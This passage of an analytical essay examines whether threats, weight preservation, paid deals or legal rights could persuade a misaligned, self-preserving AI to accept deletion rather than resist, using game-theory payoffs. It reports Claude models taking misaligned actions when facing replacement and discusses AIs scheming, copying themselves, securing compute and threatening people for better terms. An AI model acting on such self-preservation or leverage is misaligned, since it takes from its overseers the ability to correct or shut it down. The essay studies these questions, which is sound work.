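A single AI has no voters, generals or rival parties, so it can back down without fearing a coup and might lose nothing by making concessions that would humiliate a dictator. But a government could not weaken the AI's resolve by turning business leaders against it, as sanctions may have done in Libya. This difference may not last if many AIs interact, because they could develop a kind of politics. Goldstein describes how they might pool money, vote online and use cyberattacks to punish members that broke the rules.

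AIs and people may also struggle to agree on how to limit a conflict. States can recognise a border or agree to spare cities. Goldstein argues that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, and so may lack the shared points of reference that make such limits possible. This is a problem for coercive diplomacy, which depends on using a little force to suggest that more could follow. If a government shuts down one data centre as a warning, the AI might interpret this as the first step towards its deletion and respond with all the force available to it.

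*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) goes further and argues that the threat of retaliation cannot coerce a highly capable AI outside human control. Once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may lose their effect. This is plausible if people can no longer harm the AI. But the paper also describes the AI as self-preserving, which means it has something to lose. Once it is self-sufficient, governments would lack a way to threaten it, but they might still have one while it depends on people for chips and electricity.

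### Inducements that might lower an AI's resistance

Since heavier threats add little when the demand is deletion, several researchers have proposed reducing what the AI loses by complying, most simply by keeping its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives shutdown avoidance as one reason for changing how the company retires models. In Anthropic's evaluations, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company has committed to preserving weights and interviewing models about their retirement. Claude Opus 3 was its first model to go through the full process.

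Stored weights do not advance an AI's goal unless someone runs them again. In the earlier example, the AI would accept retirement without resisting only if it thought it had more than a 40 per cent chance of later achieving its full 80 units. Preserving a misaligned model also creates a continuing risk, since someone might steal or restart it.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, doubts that preserving model weights is a good way to prevent dangerous resistance. *Model weight preservation* takes a similar view of the policy's direct benefits, but considers it a good precedent that developers could improve on. The precedent could matter later because an AI deciding whether to trust a company's promise may know how the company treated earlier models.

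Deals would offer an AI more than survival in storage. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and colleagues, suggests paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. It covers AIs that conspire against people but have no reasonable chance of taking over. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of keeping its 80 units by resisting gives up only 8 units on average by surrendering. At 70 per cent, it would give up 56 and need a much larger payment. The best time to bargain would therefore be while the AI is weak, but that is also when developers have the least reason to think they need its consent.

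The AI would have to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* warns that this may be difficult because people have so much control over AIs. An AI may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. Even if its developer is sincere, a government could later seize the payment or order the AI's deletion. Pauly found the same problem in Libya. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so the AI doesn't have to rely on long-term promises. Such deals would work for a small exchange, such as computing time for information. They would be less useful to an AI that cared only about what happened decades from now.

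Developers would also need to know what to offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal normally requires one party to want something and the other to know about it. A payment for admitting misalignment could encourage false confessions. And if AIs got better terms by making threats than by cooperating quietly, they would have a reason to threaten.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights instead of striking individual bargains with them. They start from a game in which humanity and an AI each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

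| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Assuring the AI that people would not attack could not solve this, because the AI would then gain even more by attacking them.

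A right not to be deleted could give the AI a reason to obey, but the arrangement is fragile. Suppose that under this right, the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys while people continue to exploit its work, and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to an attack worth 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. But if the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent is 3,999 instead of 5,000, people cannot give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000 for themselves. The right also lacks credibility, because people would benefit from taking it back and might want to do so before the AI grew stronger.

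Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People might trade computing power for medical discoveries, for example, and both sides would gain. If the expected value of future trade is large enough, both sides would do better from peace than from victory. These rights would also give the AI something to lose other than its existence, so courts could impose graduated penalties. In the terms of the earlier formula, the rights would be an inducement that also makes new threats possible.

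Contract rights would still leave a problem of trust, because in Salib and Goldstein's final model each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, but attacks if it expects an attack. The model's payoffs are assumptions, and Salib and Goldstein say other games could describe the relationship. If both sides already prefer peace, as in the security dilemma described earlier, better assurances might be enough without new rights.

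A more serious objection is that an AI could use its property to buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including disclosure to regulators and a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. They oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce freely or a right to comprehensive privacy. But a government that cannot monitor or shut down an AI may also be unable to enforce these duties.

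*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents a model in which a misaligned and acquisitive AI chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. The AI cooperates when people can credibly punish theft. Without that threat, competition can still limit how much it takes, because people can move to a rival AI, but they end up worse off. On this account, rights and deals work best while governments still have some power to coerce the AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights will make no difference if the first AI considered for them is already strong enough to destroy humanity at little loss to itself.
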